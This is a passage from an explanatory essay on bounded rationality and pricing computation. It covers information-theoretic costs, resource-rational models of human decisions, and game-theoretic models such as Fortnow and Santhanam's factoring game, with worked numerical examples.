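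A small charge for memory can also make cooperation stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as limiting the number of states did. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In this version the machine receives that move as input, so it needs no memory. As with grim trigger, the only way to gain against it is to defect in the last round, which requires memory to count the rounds. With the payoffs Halpern and Pass use, the defection gains 2 points. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, a gain of 2 points in round 100 is worth about 0.00005 points, so any larger charge for memory makes the defection unprofitable.

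### When the price is information

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, measure the cost of a decision by how far it moves the agent from its default behaviour. The agent starts with a default policy p₀, which gives each option x a probability p₀(x), and thinking changes this to a new policy p. The agent maximises

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x)).

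The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p₀, a standard measure of the information needed to turn one distribution into the other. With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. A large β gives the divergence little weight.

We can find the best policy without calculus. Let Z = Σ p₀(x)e^(βU(x)), and let p*(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x))/Z, which adds up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

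U(x) = (1/β)[ln(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + ln Z].

If we substitute this for U(x), the default p₀ cancels, and the quantity to maximise becomes

(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p*(x)).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The remaining sum is the divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and is zero only if p = p*. The optimum is therefore p*, which gives each option x a probability proportional to p₀(x)e^(βU(x)).

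Suppose two actions have utilities 1 and 0, the default gives each probability 1/2, and β = 1. The better action then gets probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.731.

| Probability of the better action | Expected utility | Cost in nats | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the default) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.731 (the optimum) | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

An agent can follow the optimal policy without calculating it. The agent draws an option from the default and accepts it with probability e^(β(U − U_max)), where U_max is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example, it always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one 36.8% of the time. It needs 1.46 draws on average and ends up choosing the better action 73.1% of the time. The number of draws depends on how common good options are, so choosing among a million options takes no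 more draws than choosing among a hundred if the utilities are distributed the same way.

The optimum follows from an exact formula and doesn't depend on a lower bound or conjecture. But it is optimal for the stated price, and a designer still has to check whether that price is related to the machine's running time.

### Prices in the study of the mind

Psychologists use priced computation to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic as the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the opportunity cost of the time and mental resources it uses. Their method has five steps:

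1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms the mind might use, with their costs and the value of greater accuracy.
3. Find the algorithm in this class with the best trade-off.
4. Compare its predictions with data.
5. Revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if they are realistic enough.

The third step resembles Russell and Subramanian's construction, because the researcher has already chosen which algorithms will compete.

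A common experiment asks people whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. Participants answer at their own pace over many trials and try to earn the most points per second. A longer look makes an answer more reliable but leaves time for fewer answers. In the usual model, a person adds up the evidence for each side and answers when one side's lead reaches a threshold. Bogacz and colleagues showed in 2006 that this method reaches any required accuracy as fast as possible, and they derived the threshold that earns the most points per second.

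In a simplified version that shows the trade-off, each glance takes a tenth of a second and points to the right answer 70% of the time. A correct answer earns one point, and a two-second pause separates trials.

| Lead required before answering | Correct answers | Average glances | Points in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 84% | 3.4 | 216 |
| 3 | 93% | 6.4 | 211 |
| 4 | 97% | 9.3 | 198 |

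A lead of two earns the most, so it is the optimal threshold. Lieder and Griffiths report a comparison with this threshold which found that people tend to gather too much information before they answer, contrary to the common view that people decide too quickly. The threshold is optimal without any hardness assumption, because participants are charged for evidence, which they can get only by looking.

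Other researchers have applied the same measure more widely. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores people and planning algorithms by their expected reward minus the cost of computation. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that some proposals for AI alignment have adopted the idea because the people whose goals an AI system should serve have limited cognitive abilities.

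A common criticism is that a suitable choice of costs can make any behaviour look optimal. Halpern and Pass concede that this is mathematically true. For any strategies that programs can carry out in an ordinary game, the costs of all other strategies can be set so high that each player does best to keep its own. Ortega and colleagues likewise remark that every policy maximises some objective.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that they offer resource rationality as a method for generating models of thought, not as a new standard for judging people. They think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they expect researchers to base the assumed limits on evidence. Halpern and Pass suggest a way to test one such limit. If people cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because counting rounds is a burden, a display showing how many rounds remain should change their behaviour.

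The reply is convincing where researchers set or measure the penalty for computation independently of the behaviour they want to explain. In the dot experiments, the main penalty is for time, which a clock measures, and the theory could fail and partly did. The reply is much weaker where researchers infer the penalty from that behaviour. In either case, a good fit does not prove that the mind runs the best program it could, because the third step compares only the algorithms the researcher thought of.

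### Why bits are not steps

The information-theoretic measure can greatly understate the computation needed to answer a question. Consider two yes-or-no questions: whether 15 is divisible by 3, and whether the smaller prime factor of a certain 10,000-bit number ends in a 3. For an agent that starts from even odds, becoming certain of the right answer counts as one bit in both cases. That is the maximum for such an agent on any yes-or-no question, however long the answer takes to find. A child can answer the first question, but the second may be infeasible for every known method on an ordinary computer.

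The sampling procedure has the same difficulty. To decide whether to accept the answer "yes", the agent has to know that answer's utility, which depends on whether "yes" is correct. Ortega and colleagues assume in their basic illustration that the agent can evaluate any option in a constant number of steps. For a hard yes-or-no question, this means assuming that the agent can find the correct answer in a constant number of steps.

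Even when options are easy to evaluate, the charge grows much more slowly than the work, because Ortega and colleagues derive it from the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Finding one particular option among a million takes a million blind draws on average, and the charge is about 20 bits. Finding one among a trillion takes a million times as many draws, but the charge only doubles, to about 40 bits.

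This measure can also greatly overestimate the computation needed, because real programs don't have to search blindly. Suppose two 400-digit numbers have a 100-digit greatest common factor. Singling it out from all 100-digit numbers takes about 332 bits, or roughly 10^100 random draws. Euclid's algorithm typically finds it in about 600 divisions.

A related mismatch affects the value of information. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives the example of a safe containing a secret number between 1 and 1,000, which is worth $1 million to learn. The combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to reveal the first 20. By the usual calculation these digits are worthless, since each possible secret still has probability 1/1,000. Yet they reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million.

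Halpern and Pass therefore define the value of computational information as the gain in expected utility after a deduction for the computation used. They also allow the agent to be unsure how long a program will take or whether its output is correct, although both are mathematically determined. They represent this uncertainty with logically impossible states of the world, such as one in which a certain prime number is composite. The agent's probabilities for these states are part of the problem description. Halpern and Pass don't specify how a limited reasoner should arrive at these probabilities, and they acknowledge that calculating them may itself demand a lot of computation.

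### When running time sets the price

If the charge depends on the steps a machine actually takes, it no longer treats easy questions like hard ones, but proving that a program is optimal again requires a lower bound. Suppose the designer who wants to recognise cliques gets 1 point for each right answer and loses 0.1 points per second. The existing program is right 80% of the time and takes one second, so it scores 0.7 on average. A rival that is right only 75% of the time but takes 0.4 seconds scores 0.71. To prove the existing program optimal, the designer must show, for every t up to 3, that no program averaging t seconds is right more often than 0.7 + 0.1t. A fixed limit of one second required only a single bound.

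The proof is easy when the charge for computation is very high or zero. If the charge for just reading the network exceeds what a correct answer can add, the best program gives a fixed answer. If there is no charge, a program that tries every group of people is optimal because it is always right. Between these extremes, the best program depends on how quickly a program can reach each level of accuracy.

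Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, show how the conjecture becomes necessary again. In their game, Alice sends Bob a number and Bob tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser 1, but each step a player computes multiplies that player's payoff by 1 − δ, for some small δ. With δ = 10^-12, Bob gains from factoring only if it takes fewer than about 690 billion steps. Otherwise he does better to give up at once and get 1.

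Fortnow and Santhanam then let both players' discounts shrink towards zero, as they would if computers kept getting faster, with Bob's discount a fixed power of Alice's. If Bob can efficiently factor nearly all numbers from any source that Alice can sample quickly, he wins in every equilibrium, provided his computer is fast enough relative to hers. If some such source produces numbers that are hard to factor on average, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice wins. The game is well defined either way, but we can't know whether Alice can win without knowing whether factoring is hard.

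Alice's winning equilibrium also depends on the order of choosing programs and discounts. It holds against any fixed program for Bob as the discounts shrink. But if Bob may choose a new program for each discount, he can store the factors of every number Alice might send and look them up in the time it takes to read her number. Stored answers cause the same problem for Russell and Subramanian's printed definition of asymptotic bounded optimality. A penalty for program length would lower the payoff from using such tables, and Halpern and Pass's complexity function allows one.

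Halpern and Pass need a similar assumption to explain how tennis players serve. A server has to be unpredictable, but randomising well takes effort. In their model, the server stretches a short random seed into a long sequence of lefts and rights, and the receiver loses a few points for trying to predict it. Suppose no program within the receiver's limits can correctly guess more than 50.1% of 1,000 serves. If a right guess earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, guessing gains at most 2 points on average, so a charge of 2 points removes any reason to try. This argument requires a pseudorandom generator that is secure against such programs.

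None of these theories includes a penalty for finding the best program. Ortega and colleagues object that penalizing deliberation leads to the regress Das described, so they treat the agent as if its deliberation were interrupted at an unpredictable moment. Halpern and Pass assume that players know the best machine from experience or analysis, and Lieder and Griffiths attribute the search to evolution, learning and cognitive development. Like Icard's reply, these answers help the agent but not the designer.

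MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, accepts this separation between the standard and the means of meeting it. MacFie assumes an analyst who can evaluate any proposed method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, but admits this is false. Modelling the analyst's own limits would start another regress, so maximising remains the right standard even when nobody can yet find the maximum. This is a reasonable way to define a goal, but it doesn't show that any particular program meets it.
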